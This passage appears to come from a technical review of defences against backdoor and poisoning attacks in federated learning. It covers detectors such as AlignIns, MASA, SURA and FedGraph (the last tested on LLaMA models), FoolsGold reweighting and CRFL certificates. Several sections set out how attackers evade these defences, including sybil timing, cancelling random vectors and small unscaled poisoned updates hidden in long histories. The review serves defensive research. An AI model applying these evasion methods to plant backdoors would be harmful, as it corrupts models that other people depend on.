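Shi, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Optimal Complexity in Byzantine-Robust Distributed Stochastic Optimization with Data Heterogeneity*, put a number on what remains. They divide the final error, measured by the length of the true gradient, into a part that shrinks with more computation and a part that never does. The permanent part is at least of order

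$$\rho^{1/2}\,\delta^{1/2}\,\zeta$$

Here $\zeta^2$ bounds how much honest clients' true gradients differ, on average, from their common mean. As before, $\delta$ is the share of malicious clients, and $\rho$ is lower for more robust aggregation rules. If all clients have the same kind of data, $\zeta$ is zero and the permanent error disappears. Otherwise, quadrupling the number of malicious clients doubles the permanent error.

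Shi and colleagues also designed methods that carry information from one step to the next. For the non-convex losses typical of neural networks, these methods match the lower bound up to logarithmic factors. They make the temporary error shrink faster but don't remove the permanent error. Memory can therefore reduce the error caused by the noise $\sigma^2$ in the first theorem, but not the error caused by lasting differences between honest clients. This result is also about accuracy, but for backdoors it suggests that a record can show that a client differs persistently from the rest, and that other evidence is needed to decide whether the difference is harmful.

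### What a closer look at one round can catch

Recent detectors look for that evidence in the updates themselves. *Detecting Backdoor Attacks in Federated Learning via Direction Alignment Inspection* (Xu, Zhang and Hu, 2025) introduced AlignIns, which examines the direction of each update in two ways. It measures the angle between the update and the parameters of the current global model. It also finds whether most clients increased or decreased each parameter, then computes how often a client agrees with the majority on the 30% of parameters that client changed most. If either score is more than one standard deviation from the median, AlignIns discards the update. It clips the remaining updates to their median length and averages them.

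Xu and colleagues assume that updates arrive anonymously, so the server cannot keep a record of clients. On non-IID CIFAR-10 data, none of the three main attacks reached an ASR above 3% against their defence. Much of this protection came from combining the steps. Under an attack with a simple fixed trigger, each direction check alone left an ASR above 75%, both together left 47%, and adding the final clipping reduced it to 1.7%.

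The paper also bounds how far the defended model can drift from one trained by honest clients alone. The bound contains a factor of at least $2^{\phi(T)}$, where $\phi(T)$ is the sum of the squared server learning rates over $T$ rounds. With a constant rate of 1, that factor is at least $2^{150}$ after 150 rounds, so the bound rules out very little. The bound stays finite over an unlimited number of rounds only if the learning rate decays fast enough.

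### Probing a client's model

MASA, a detector from the same researchers, tests how each client's model responds to machine unlearning, in which the server adjusts the model to raise its loss on clean examples. Xu, Zhang and Hu explain in *Identify Backdoored Model in Federated Learning via Individual Unlearning* (2024) that the parameters that hold a backdoor are mostly inactive on clean inputs. Unlearning therefore mainly changes the other parameters, and a backdoored model's loss rises faster than an honest one's. MASA does this to every client's model in each round and rejects those with unusually high losses. To reduce the effect of non-IID data, it first mixes some of the round's average update into each model.

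MASA needs either clean data (500 images in its main tests) or images from a generative model that resemble the training data. *Data-Efficient Unlearning-Based Backdoor Detection in Federated Learning* (Kim, Cai and colleagues, 2026) introduces SURA, a detector that needs only ten clean images. SURA reuses these images for 12 steps of reverse training. Before measuring the loss, it restores certain running statistics stored in the network, because reverse training distorts them differently for each client. On CIFAR-100, the mean ASR over six attacks was 0.53% with SURA, compared with 80% for MASA with the same ten images.

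One of the six attacks was a backdoor version of "a little is enough", the attack that lowered accuracy under every memoryless rule in the 2021 experiments. This version reached an ASR of only 1.4% against SURA and 0.3% against AlignIns. A disguise that works against a median can therefore fail against a more detailed check.

SURA has limits, however. When Kim and colleagues used the same settings for a different network on CIFAR-10, the mean ASR rose to 26%. It reached 95% when the attacker knew the ten images exactly and adjusted both the direction and the size of its updates. With similar adjustments but no knowledge of the images, the ASR stayed below 1%.

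### Adaptive scaling and graphs of clients

*FAROS* adjusts its sensitivity in each round. After normalising the updates, it raises the magnitude of every value to a power $\varphi$ and keeps the sign. With $\varphi = 2$, values of 0.9 and 0.1 become 0.81 and 0.01, so their ratio grows from 9 to 81. $\varphi$ is high when the updates in a round are very similar, which could indicate a well-hidden attack. It stays near 1 when they are widely spread, so that unusual honest clients do not look more suspicious than they should. The server then averages the updates from a core group of the most similar clients and keeps the updates closest to that average.

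*FAROS* is meant to counter attackers who alternate between hiding and attacking forcefully, but the server keeps no client records between rounds. Adaptive scaling did not help by itself. Against an attack that used rare images and kept its updates close to the global model, the attack success rate (ASR) was 8.2% with adaptive scaling alone and 6.0% with Scope, the earlier method that *FAROS* extends. Only the combination of adaptive scaling and the core group improved on Scope, with an ASR of 4.4%. Some of the figures are uncertain because the paper's text and tables disagree. For the same attack in the main CIFAR-10 test, the table gives 2.67% and the text gives 4.67%. The method also assumes that most of the clients sampled in each round are honest, which random sampling can violate.

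*FedGraph* (Chen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) defends language models by looking for clients whose updates are too similar. Honest clients fine-tune on different texts, so their updates vary, while malicious clients share a goal and produce similar updates. The server builds a graph that connects two clients if the cosine similarity of their updates exceeds 0.8. It then describes each client by three measures of its position in the graph, such as its number of connections, and excludes clients that do not fit the main group. An attacker who sends only one malicious client per round would not produce this similarity.

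In a task where the trigger made the model respond negatively, the method caught 95.5% of malicious updates and wrongly excluded 2.3% of honest ones. It did less well when the attacker wanted the model to misjudge a text's sentiment. The ASR then stayed between 29% and 50%, but the rate was about as high without the trigger, so much of this was probably ordinary error. The models also predicted text badly, with a perplexity (a measure of prediction error) of 353 with FedGraph and above 250,000 with plain averaging.

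### Attack schedules and unusual honest clients

The main results come from the following tests. The ASR is the mean over the attacks in each test.

| Detector | Test by | Task | Clients per round | ASR, plain averaging | ASR, with detector |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlignIns | Xu and colleagues | CIFAR-10, IID, 3 attacks | 20 of 20, 4 malicious | 61.7% | 2.2% |
| MASA | Xu and colleagues | CIFAR-100, IID, 3 attacks | 20 of 20, 4 malicious | 99.7% | 0.4% |
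| SURA | Kim and colleagues | CIFAR-100, non-IID, 6 attacks | 20 of 20, 4 malicious | 99.3% | 0.5% |
| FAROS | *FAROS* | CIFAR-10, non-IID, 3 attacks | 20 of 200, malicious minority | 47.6% | 2.2% |
| FedGraph | Chen and colleagues | Negative responses, LLaMA, 5 attacks | 10 of 10, up to 4 malicious | 68.1% | 0.0% |

The single-round checks did fairly well against persistent attackers. In four of the five tests, every client takes part in every round, so the malicious clients have many chances to get an update accepted. AlignIns and MASA also kept the ASR below 2% in smaller tests where the server sampled 20 of 100 clients.

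A detector does not have to catch every poisoned update, either. SURA caught 95.2% of malicious updates, so if four malicious clients sent 400 updates over 100 rounds, about 19 would have got through. The final ASR was still below 1%, so the misses evidently did not add up to a lasting backdoor.

However, the malicious clients in the AlignIns, MASA and SURA experiments generally poisoned 30% or 50% of their data, which produces a strong signal. An attacker following the logic of the lower bound would poison much less and continue for longer. These results do not show how small the poisoned share can become before a detector misses most of the malicious updates, or whether a backdoor could still form at that level.

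Results also vary from run to run. When Kim and colleagues tested AlignIns on strongly non-IID data, it kept the ASR below 1% for four attacks. For the other two, the mean ASR was about 34% with a standard deviation of 47 points, which is roughly what one complete failure in three runs would produce. An average near zero in one paper is therefore weak evidence that a detector will stop attacks in every run.

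Single-round detectors also perform poorly when honest clients have unusual data. In *DoBlock*, Tan, Li and colleagues trained models on digits from four sources, including handwriting and photographed house numbers, so the same digit looked very different from one client to another. The mean ASR was 62% under AlignIns and 35% under MASA. Main-task accuracy also fell, from 82% with plain averaging to 58% with AlignIns and 62% with MASA, which suggests that both detectors rejected many honest updates.

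Tan and colleagues propose a method in which each client keeps its own classifier and shares only a small module that adjusts the style of an image, such as its brightness or contrast. The method does not try to identify malicious clients, but the attacker has no shared classifier to corrupt. The mean attack success rate was 0.7% and accuracy was 90%. However, every client needs enough labelled data to train its own classifier.

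## Combining reweighting, a robust average, and clipping with noise in every round

The "whole-process" method of Zhou and colleagues acts before, during and after each aggregation. It is now mainly of historical interest, because its components have done poorly in other researchers' tests and newer combinations use different ones. But its rationale is still a common argument for combining defences, and the method is simple enough to work through by hand.

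### Why three phases might be better than one

Lowering the weight of suspicious clients before aggregation stops the harm early, but it does nothing about malicious clients the server fails to detect. A robust average limits the influence of those clients too, but it does not use evidence about which clients are suspicious. Clipping the model and adding noise after aggregation can help prove that small attacks will not change a prediction. But the attack is already in the model by then, and an attacker who changes the parameters only slightly may stay under the clipping limit.

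Zhou and colleagues conclude that the phases complement one another. Reweighting should remove the attackers it can find, the robust average should limit the influence of the rest, and clipping and noise should reduce any influence that remains.

Combining these defences works only if each step tends to catch the attackers that the previous one missed. *Defending the Edge* (2025), which sorts defences into the same three phases, gives some reason to doubt that they do. Attackers evade filters by imitating the statistics of honest updates, and they get past robust averages by scaling their updates down. A small update that looks ordinary evades both, and clipping also misses it because it is small.

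### FoolsGold and attackers who resemble one another

The reweighting comes from FoolsGold, a defence that Fung, Yoon and Beschastnikh proposed in *Mitigating Sybils in Federated Learning Poisoning* (2018). Sybils are false identities that let one attacker join a system many times. The researchers trained a digit classifier with ten honest clients, each holding images of a single digit, and added attackers who labelled every 1 as a 7. One attacker made the model misclassify 35.9% of the 1s, and two made it misclassify 96.2%. Two were enough because they outnumbered the only honest client that had any 1s.

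FoolsGold, like the later FedGraph, looks for updates that are too similar, assuming that sybils, unlike honest clients, share a goal. Updates from a single round are noisy, so the server sums each client's updates over the run and compares the totals.

The published version, *The Limitations of Federated Learning in Sybil Settings* (2020), reports that the defence still worked when 990 sybils faced ten honest clients. More sybils give the defence more similarity to detect. It did worst against a lone attacker, because there was no other attacker to compare it with. In one such test, on network-intrusion data, it wrongly penalised an honest client as if it were colluding with the attacker.

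Fung and colleagues therefore recommended combining FoolsGold with another defence. They tested it with Multi-Krum, which discards the updates farthest from their neighbours and averages the rest. Five sybils attacked the model together while another client tried to replace it with a single scaled-up update. Each defence alone stopped only one of the attacks, but the two together stopped both.

FoolsGold is a well-known history-based defence, but the researchers switched the history off in most of their experiments. Those results support comparing clients within a round and do not show that keeping a history helps. The researchers tested the history separately against five sybils that sent deliberately noisy updates, and the attack succeeded only when the history was off.

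Fung and colleagues also found that sybils can evade their defence by calculating how similar their histories look and sending poison only when the similarity is low. This works with enough sybils and a cautious threshold. *Towards Sybil Resilience in Decentralized Learning* (2023) points out that comparing clients also takes a lot of computation in large systems, because the number of comparisons grows with the square of the number of clients. Fifty clients need 1,225 comparisons, and 10,000 need about 50 million.

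### From similarity to a weight

Zhou and colleagues take over FoolsGold's calculation with small changes. Let $H_i$ be the sum of client $i$'s updates so far. (They write the history as a set of updates; FoolsGold adds them up.) For every pair of clients, the server computes the cosine similarity

$$s_{ij} = \frac{H_i \cdot H_j}{\lVert H_i \rVert\,\lVert H_j \rVert}$$

The similarity is 1 if the two histories point in the same direction, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they are opposite. A client's malicious score is its highest similarity to any other client, $c_i = \max_{j \neq i} s_{ij}$, so one close match is enough to give a client a high score.

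An honest client may resemble an attacker by chance, so the next step, pardoning, reduces its score. Attackers usually resemble their accomplices more than they resemble anyone else, which gives them the highest scores. If client $j$ has a higher score than client $i$, the server shrinks the similarity that counts against $i$:

$$s_{ij} \leftarrow s_{ij}\,\frac{c_i}{c_j}$$

The similarity that counts against $j$ stays the same. The server then recalculates the scores and turns them into weights, with the least suspicious client at 1:

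$$p_i = \frac{1 - c_i}{\max_j (1 - c_j)}$$

Finally, a logit function pushes high weights up and low weights down:

$$p_i \leftarrow \ln\!\left(\frac{p_i}{1 - p_i}\right) + 0.5$$

This formula divides by zero when $p_i = 1$, and the previous step always gives at least one client a weight of exactly 1. It also turns low weights negative. FoolsGold solves both problems by setting results above 1 to 1 and results below 0 to 0. Zhou and colleagues do not state these limits, but the method does not work without them. With the limits, any weight above about 0.62 becomes 1 and any below about 0.38 becomes 0, so for most clients this is close to a yes-or-no decision. The server then divides the weights by their sum.

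Zhou and colleagues also leave out one of FoolsGold's protections. A pair of sybils can add a random vector to one poisoned update and subtract it from the other. The two then look different, but the random parts cancel when the server adds the updates. FoolsGold counters this by comparing mainly the parameters that matter most to the model's output. The trick succeeded when Fung and colleagues gave all the parameters equal weight in the comparison, as Zhou and colleagues' formula does.

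### The weighted median, then clipping and noise

The server next computes a geometric median in which suspicious clients count for less. As in the ordinary version, the point $z$ minimises a weighted sum of distances to the clients' current updates $\Delta_i$, but the server now multiplies each client's record count $n_i$ by its weight $p_i$:

$$g(z) = \sum_i p_i\, n_i\, \lVert z - \Delta_i \rVert$$

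No simple formula gives the answer, so the server uses the smoothed Weiszfeld algorithm, which takes a series of weighted means. It starts from the ordinary mean, weighted by $p_i n_i$, and then repeats two steps:

$$v_i = \frac{p_i\, n_i}{\max(\lVert z - \Delta_i \rVert,\ \varepsilon)}, \qquad z \leftarrow \frac{\sum_i v_i \Delta_i}{\sum_i v_i}$$

Each step gives less weight to updates far from the current estimate. The small constant $\varepsilon$ prevents division by zero if the estimate equals one of the updates. The server stops when $g$ hardly changes from one step to the next.

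This algorithm is new in using suspicion to set the weights. Zhou and colleagues overstate its novelty by saying that earlier geometric medians treated all clients equally. Pillutla and colleagues' version already weighted clients by how much data they had.

After adding $z$ to the global model, the server clips the whole model and adds Gaussian noise:

$$w_t \leftarrow \frac{w_t}{\max(1,\ \lVert w_t \rVert / \rho_t)} + \mathcal{N}(0, \sigma^2 I), \qquad \rho_t = 0.025\,t + 2$$

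The clipping limit $\rho_t$ rises from about 2 at the start to 4.5 in round 100, which allows the model's parameters to grow. The noise added to each parameter has a standard deviation of $\sigma = 0.01$. In the last round, the server keeps the clipped model without noise, and it later makes many noisy copies of that model to calculate the certified radius.

### One round by hand

Suppose five clients with equal amounts of data train a model with two parameters. Clients A, B and C are honest, while D and E are malicious and have scaled up their updates. To keep the arithmetic short, assume each client's earlier updates all pointed in the same direction as its current one, so the server can compute the similarities from the current updates alone.

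| Client | Update | Highest similarity | After pardoning | Weight | After logit and limits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (1, 0) | 0.60, with D | 0.37 | 0.63 | 1 |
| B | (0, −1) | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| C | (−1, 0) | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| D | (3, 4) | 0.97, with E | 0.97 | 0.03 | 0 |
| E | (5, 12) | 0.97, with D | 0.97 | 0.03 | 0 |

The similarity of D and E is (3 × 5 + 4 × 12) / (5 × 13) = 0.97. A happens to resemble D, with a similarity of 0.60, and pardoning multiplies this by 0.60 / 0.97 to give 0.37. Without pardoning, A would have a weight of 0.40, which the logit would cut to 0.09.

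D and E now have no weight, so the server computes the geometric median of only A, B and C. It starts from their mean, (0, −0.33), which is 1.05, 0.67 and 1.05 away from the three updates. B is the closest, so it gets more weight in the next step, and the estimate moves to (0, −0.44). After several more steps it settles at (0, −0.58). The plain mean of all five updates is (1.6, 3.0), and their unweighted geometric median is about (0.76, 0.29). Both would have raised the second parameter, which the honest clients' updates lower on average.

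Suppose the model is at (2.4, −1.22) in round 20. Adding the median gives (2.4, −1.80), which has length 3. The limit in this round is 2.5, so the server shrinks the model to (2.0, −1.5) and adds noise of around 0.01 to each parameter. No attack was left to limit by the time the server clipped, so clipping only shrank an honest model.

The result is quite different if D is absent and E attacks alone. E's closest match is now A, at 0.38. Their scores are equal, so neither is pardoned, and both end up with a weight of 0.97. The attacker has almost as much weight as B or C, so only the geometric median limits its influence. The median is (0.33, −0.02), a large improvement on the plain mean of (1.25, 2.75), but E has still cancelled almost all of the reduction in the second parameter.

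### The loan experiment

Zhou and colleagues tested the method on 2.26 million loans from Lending Club, an American online lender. They divided the data by US state into 51 clients, as if each state had one bank, and ran experiments with 10 to 50 of them. The model was a multi-class logistic regression, which is linear and has no hidden layers. It used 90 features to predict which of nine statuses a loan had, such as "Fully Paid" or "Charged Off".

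The attack was model replacement. Malicious clients behaved honestly in every round but one, when they trained on poisoned records and scaled up their updates. In the paper's example, they slightly raised two features that record seriously overdue accounts and labelled the loans "Fully Paid". A bank using the model would then approve some high-risk borrowers, whereas the attack with ten mortgage accounts made it reject creditworthy ones.

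The main comparison covers methods trained with 20 clients, four of them malicious. Certified accuracy is the share of test records that the model classifies correctly and whose prediction an attack of a given size provably cannot change, averaged over a range of attack sizes. A missed attacker is a malicious client whose final weight exceeds the average of one twentieth.

| Method | Accuracy | Certified accuracy | Missed attackers |
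|---|---|---|---|
| Clipping each update, noise on the model | 57.62% | 57.28% | 100% |
| Krum | 68.71% | 66.01% | 0% |
| CRFL (clipping and noise on the model) | 71.67% | 68.95% | 100% |
| CRFL with the geometric median | 73.47% | 71.72% | 50% |
| Geometric median | 75.05% | 72.95% | 50% |
| Full method | 76.78% | 76.10% | 0% |

The full method came first in certified accuracy. It also had the highest accuracy in seven of the eight combinations of clients and attackers, though it beat the best alternative by only 0.3 to 1.7 percentage points. In the eighth, with four attackers among ten clients, the geometric median alone did slightly better, at 73.90% against 73.37%.

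Zhou and colleagues then removed one phase at a time:

| Version | Accuracy | Certified accuracy | Missed attackers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 76.78% | 76.10% | 0% |
| Without reweighting | 73.47% | 71.72% | 25% |
| Without the geometric median | 72.22% | 69.27% | 0% |
| Without clipping and noise | 75.18% | 58.80% | 0% |

Removing any phase made the results worse, which supports the idea that the phases complement one another. Removing the median reduced accuracy the most, and removing clipping and noise reduced certified accuracy the most. The drop in certified accuracy is partly to be expected, because the proof depends on the noise.

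The loss of accuracy without clipping and noise is more surprising. In a separate test, halving the noise raised accuracy to 77.82% and tripling it lowered accuracy to 68.10%, so removing the noise should have helped. Either clipping itself improves this model, or results vary by more than a point from run to run. The paper doesn't report how much they vary.

Some of its reported numbers also disagree. The version without reweighting is the same method as CRFL with the geometric median, and the two have identical accuracies, but one table gives 25% missed attackers and the other 50%. For the same setting, the certified rate, which is the share of records covered by the proof whether or not the prediction is correct, is 99.66% in one table and 90.26% in another.

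### What the loan results leave unmeasured

Zhou and colleagues do not report an attack success rate (ASR), the most direct test of whether a backdoor survived. With 20 clients, accuracy stayed between 76.7% and 76.9% whether one or nine were malicious. This could mean the defence worked, but accuracy would also stay stable if the backdoor succeeded, because a backdoor does not change predictions on ordinary inputs.

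The count of missed attackers is also less informative than it looks. It uses the weights from the last Weiszfeld step, which are low for any update far from the median. When E attacked alone in the hand-worked round, its final weight was about 2%, compared with an average of 25%, so this measure would count it as caught. Yet E's update had length 13, so even 2% of the weight was enough to cancel most of the honest change. The measure also ignores honest clients that wrongly lose their weight, so Krum too scores 0%, by choosing one honest client and discarding everyone else.

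Only the similarity score uses the method's memory. The test covers only one attack round, so it does not show how much that memory helps against an attack over many rounds.

A long record can hide an attack. Suppose two malicious clients send honest updates of length 1 for 49 rounds, each in a constant direction at right angles to the other's. In round 50, both send the same poisoned update, at right angles to both earlier directions. A server that compared only the round 50 updates would find a similarity of 1. The accumulated histories have a similarity of $1/(49^2 + 1)$, or 0.0004, if the poisoned updates have length 1, and 0.81 if the attackers scale them up to length 100. A server using the record can therefore detect the kind of scaled attack that Zhou and colleagues tested, but could miss an unscaled one. If the two clients sent only the unscaled poisoned update from round 50 onward,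 they would need 49 such rounds to reach a similarity of 0.5.

Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that they used a single dataset and did not study how the model's structure affects robustness. Neural networks are harder to defend than logistic regression because they give an attacker far more room to hide a backdoor.

### The same ingredients in other tests

Dao and colleagues also tested FoolsGold, the geometric median and clipping, each on its own, in the CIFAR-10 experiment where they found opposite weaknesses in Krum and the trimmed mean. Their clipping limits each round's change to the model, not the length of the whole model.

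| Defence | ASR, repeated poisoning | ASR, one scaled-up round |
|---|---|---|
| Plain averaging | 58.2% | 99.4% |
| FoolsGold | 86.5% | 100.0% |
| Geometric median | 81.0% | 23.3% |
| Norm clipping | 48.9% | 0.0% |

Clipping stopped the single-round attack, and the geometric median greatly reduced it. The loan experiment also used a single-round attack, so its good results may be weak evidence of protection against slower attacks. Under repeated poisoning, none of the three defenses gave much protection, and two did worse than plain averaging.

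FoolsGold's failure under repeated poisoning fits its known weakness against a lone attacker. With ten malicious clients among 100 and ten clients sampled at random each round, about 61% of the rounds that contain any attacker contain only one. The single-round result is harder to explain, because all the attackers took part in that round. FoolsGold may have failed there because it does not limit the length of an update, so a scaled-up update can do damage even with a small weight. Fung and colleagues had left scaled updates out of their threat model because they expected other defences to handle them.

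In an earlier test, adding clipping and noise to either reweighting or a robust average did not stop the backdoor. Ozdayi, Kantarcioglu and Gel (2020), in *Defending against Backdoors in Federated Learning with Robust Learning Rate*, trained a model on images of clothing spread evenly over the clients, 10% of which were malicious. With clipping and noise, the ASR was 100% under FoolsGold and 99.5% under the coordinate-wise median. FoolsGold gives less weight to clients that send similar updates, but honest clients with similar data also do this, so all clients got about the same weight.

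Ozdayi and colleagues' own defence counts how many clients' updates would raise each parameter and how many would lower it. If the majority is too small, the server moves that parameter the opposite way. This reduced the attack success rate to 0%, or 0.5% with clipping and noise. Neither they nor Dao and colleagues tested Zhou and colleagues' three phases together, so the full combination might do better than its parts. The obvious remaining test is against attackers who poison many rounds with small updates.

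### Choosing parts that fail differently

Some newer combinations still assume that attackers resemble one another. *A Multi-Granularity Clustering Approach for Federated Backdoor Defense with the Adam Optimizer*, a 2025 conference paper by Yuan, Zhang and colleagues, describes one called FLAC. In the first of its three stages, the server measures how similar the clients' models are and how similarly they have changed over the last three rounds. It gives extra weight to the output layer, which an attacker most needs to change.

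FLAC then groups the clients in two ways. The first links them all into a tree by similarity, cuts the longest link and treats the tighter of the two groups as suspicious. The second looks for dense clusters and outliers. The server excludes every client that either method flags, unless that would remove more than half of them. It clips the remaining models to a limit that depends on how much the accepted models vary, then averages them. Yuan and colleagues expect a few attackers to evade the clustering and rely on the clipping to limit them. FLAC has no robust average, and its memory goes back only three rounds.

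*Hammer and Anvil* proposes a theory of which defences to combine, based on how far an attack's updates lie, on average, from honest ones. Outlier detection and robust averaging work against large deviations, because the first spots distant updates and the second limits their influence. Removal methods such as fine-tuning work against small deviations, because a little retraining erases a weakly planted backdoor. Two defences of the same type miss the same attacks, even if they act in different phases.

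The experiments support this for FLAME, which combines clustering, clipping and noise, so its design is similar to that of Zhou and colleagues' method. The attacker knew the defence and all the honest updates. The ASR on CIFAR-10 was 55.6% with two malicious clients among 20 and 98.3% with eight. The paper also predicts that FoolsGold with Krum would fail, because a single malicious client could break Krum and FoolsGold does not detect a single client. It does not test that pair directly.

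By the same reasoning, several parts of Zhou and colleagues' method protect against large deviations, but the method offers little protection against small ones. Reweighting can still expose small updates that point the same way, because cosine similarity ignores length. But if a malicious client adds a little poison to an honest update, the honest part determines most of the direction, and the similarity stays low.

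*Hammer and Anvil* instead pairs a detector with fine-tuning after aggregation. Neither is enough alone, since one malicious client reached an ASR of 97.3% against Krum and 87.5% against the fine-tuning, which clips its own steps to avoid damaging the model. The paper reports that fine-tuning combined with Krum, FLAME, or a third detector withstood every attack in its tests. Fine-tuning requires clean data, however. The standard set had 2,000 images, about as many as an average client held, so the server needs either one client it can trust completely or data from outside the federation.

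## Guarantees that cover the whole training run

Experiments can only show that a defence stops the attacks somebody has tried. A certificate is a proof that no attack within a stated limit, tried or not, can change a prediction. Zhou and colleagues' method has such a certificate, adapted from CRFL. Two other approaches define the limit as a number of malicious clients instead, and their guarantees hold however many rounds those clients attack in.

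### What a certificate promises

A certificate compares two training runs that are identical except for the attack. In the loan example, the malicious bank trains on altered records in one run and on the original records in the other. For a given applicant, the certificate guarantees that both finished models make the same prediction, provided the attack stays within the limit. Nobody has to carry out the run without the attack, because the proof only needs a bound on how much the two runs can differ.

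The guarantee applies to one input at a time, and a borderline applicant may have none. It ensures only that the model makes the same prediction a clean model would have made for that input, even if the input contains a trigger. If the clean model would have wrongly rejected someone, the certified model will too.

### CRFL's comparison of two runs

*CRFL* (Xie, Chen and colleagues, 2021) describes its method as the first general framework for certifying federated learning against backdoors. In each round, the server clips the whole model to a maximum length $\rho$ and adds noise with standard deviation $\sigma$, as in the last phase of Zhou and colleagues' method. After training, 1,000 noisy copies of the model vote on each prediction.

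The proof covers only attacks in which all the malicious clients act in the same single round, the kind Zhou and colleagues later tested. Each one alters a fixed share of its records and scales up its update by a fixed factor. The certified radius limits $\lVert\delta\rVert$, the straight-line distance between an original record and its altered version.

The proof also requires a convex loss (one shaped like a single bowl) and a small learning rate. It further requires that altering a record by some distance changes its gradient by at most $L$ times that distance. Logistic regression can meet these conditions, and it is the only model Xie, Chen and colleagues tested. The proof does not cover neural networks, because their loss is not convex.

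With one attacker, the argument has four steps:

1. Both runs enter the attack round with the same model. If the attacker alters a share $r$ of its records, its gradient changes by at most $rL\lVert\delta\rVert$. Over $\tau$ local training steps with learning rate $\eta$, its model moves at most $2\tau\eta rL\lVert\delta\rVert$ away from the clean one. The attacker then multiplies its update by $\gamma$, and the server gives it a weight of $q$. Honest updates are the same in both runs and cancel, so the two global models are at most $d = 2q\gamma\tau\eta rL\lVert\delta\rVert$ apart.
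2. The noise partly hides this gap. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how easily someone could tell two random distributions apart. For two models that are $d$ apart and have the same noise, it is $d^2/2\sigma^2$.
3. After the attack, both runs go through the same steps with the same clean data, so the divergence cannot grow. Each later round multiplies the bound by $2\Phi(\rho/\sigma) - 1$, where $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution.
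4. Let $p_A$ be a lower bound on the share of noisy copies that vote for the winning class, and $p_B$ an upper bound for the runner-up. The winner stays the same as long as the divergence is at most $-\ln\big(1 - (\sqrt{p_A} - \sqrt{p_B})^2\big)$.

Solving for the size of the alteration gives the certified radius, where $t_a$ is the attack round and $T$ the last round:

$$\text{radius} = \frac{\sigma}{\sqrt{2}\,q\gamma\tau\eta rL}\sqrt{\frac{-\ln\big(1 - (\sqrt{p_A} - \sqrt{p_B})^2\big)}{\prod_{t=t_a+1}^{T}\big(2\Phi(\rho_t/\sigma_t) - 1\big)}}$$

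In CRFL's loan experiment, 20 banks trained the model. One of them altered 5% of its records, trained for 143 steps with a learning rate of 0.001 and multiplied its update by 10. It attacked in round 6, when $\rho$ was 2.15 and $L$ was about 3.3. Suppose the banks have equal weight, and 760 of the 1,000 noisy copies vote "Charged Off" for some applicant while 40 vote for the runner-up. After allowing about 0.06 for sampling error, $p_A = 0.70$ and $p_B = 0.10$. If the later rounds contribute nothing, the radius is 0.34.

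All features in this dataset run from 0 to 1. An attacker could raise two of them by up to 0.24 each without changing this prediction. The attack in the experiment raised each by 0.07, which is well within the radius.

But the attacker also changed the labels. The formula that Xie, Chen and colleagues use for $L$, $\sqrt{2 + 2\rho + \rho^2}$, assumes that a record keeps its label. If a label is written as nine numbers, with a 1 for the correct class and 0 elsewhere, changing it is an alteration of size $\sqrt{2}$, or about 1.4, which is four times the radius in the example. The theorem allows for changed labels in principle, but the radii in the experiments cover only the changed features.

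The radius also depends on things the server would not know, such as how many clients are malicious, how many records they altered and how much they scaled up their updates. The server has to assume values for these, so the certificate is only as reliable as those assumptions.

### How much later rounds help

Step 3 is the part of the proof that spans many rounds. Clipping keeps both models within a distance $\rho$ of zero, so they are at most $2\rho$ apart. If the noise is large compared with that distance, the distributions of the two noisy models overlap substantially even in the worst case, and each round removes some of the attack's effect. If the noise is small, models at the maximum distance remain easy to distinguish, and the bound hardly shrinks.

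| $\rho/\sigma$ | Factor per round | After 10 rounds | After 100 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.683 | 0.022 | practically 0 |
| 2 | 0.954 | 0.63 | 0.010 |
| 3 | 0.997 | 0.97 | 0.76 |
| 4 | 0.9999 | 0.999 | 0.99 |
| 200 | practically 1 | practically 1 | practically 1 |

The last row is the relevant one because, in all three of CRFL's experiments, $\sigma$ was 0.01 and $\rho$ started above 2 and rose, so the ratio was always above 200. Zhou and colleagues use the same values as CRFL's loan experiment. At a ratio of 200, the factor differs from 1 by less than $10^{-8600}$, which is too little to matter in a training run of any possible length.

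Xie, Chen and colleagues noticed that the largest radius stopped growing when they trained for longer, and attributed this to numerical problems in calculating $\Phi$. A computer does round the factor to 1, but the exact value would be no more useful. They also advise keeping $\rho/\sigma$ low if later rounds are meant to increase the radius.

That advice is hard to follow. The loan model has 810 weights, from 90 features and nine classes. Noise of 0.01 on each weight has a total length of about $0.01 \times \sqrt{810} = 0.28$, compared with a clipping limit of about 2. A ratio of 1 with the same limit would require a $\sigma$ of 2, which gives noise of length 57. Even a ratio of 4, at which later rounds contribute almost nothing, would mean noise about seven times as long as the model. The problem is worse for models with more parameters, because the length of the noise grows with the square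 root of their number.

Much smaller increases in noise already hurt accuracy. Tripling the noise did so in Zhou and colleagues' tests, but still left $\rho/\sigma$ above 60. *On the Vulnerability of Backdoor Defenses for Federated Learning* (2023) tested CRFL against a stronger attack and found that noise large enough for the radius to cover the trigger stopped the attack but greatly reduced accuracy.

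Honest training reduces an attack's effect in practice. Xie, Chen and colleagues trained a clean and a poisoned model side by side on handwritten digits, and the distance between them shrank after the attack round. The proof doesn't account for this shrinkage. With these settings, the certified radius is no larger than if the attack had come at the very end of training.

This also matters for attacks over many rounds, which the theorem does not cover. Xie, Chen and colleagues suggest extending it by repeating the analysis for each attack. The server adds fresh noise every round, so the divergences from separate attack rounds add up, and with a factor of 1 none of them shrinks in later rounds. Attacking in $k$ rounds then divides the radius by $\sqrt{k}$. In the loan example, 100 attack rounds would reduce it from 0.34 to 0.034 (ignoring the slow rise in the clipping limit), which is about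 a third the size of the trigger in the experiment. If the attacker stopped scaling up its updates by 10, the radius for 100 rounds would return to 0.34, the same as for a single scaled-up update.

### The whole-process method's radius of 24,000

Zhou and colleagues use CRFL's formula for their own method, but replace the fixed weight $q$ with the weight each attacker has after the geometric median. Halving an attacker's weight doubles the radius, so a defence that gives detected attackers almost no weight gets a very large radius. With 20 clients, four of them malicious, they report a radius of about 24,000 (given as a base-10 logarithm, 4.38), compared with about 1 for plain CRFL. If only the weights differed, each attacker's weight would have to be about two millionths.

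No attack could be anywhere near that large. Every feature runs from 0 to 1, so changing all 90 as much as possible gives an alteration of $\sqrt{90}$, or about 9.5. Any radius above 9.5 covers every possible change, so a radius of 24,000 is no better than one of 10. The attacker in the experiment changes far less, adding 0.07 to two features and capping the result at 1.

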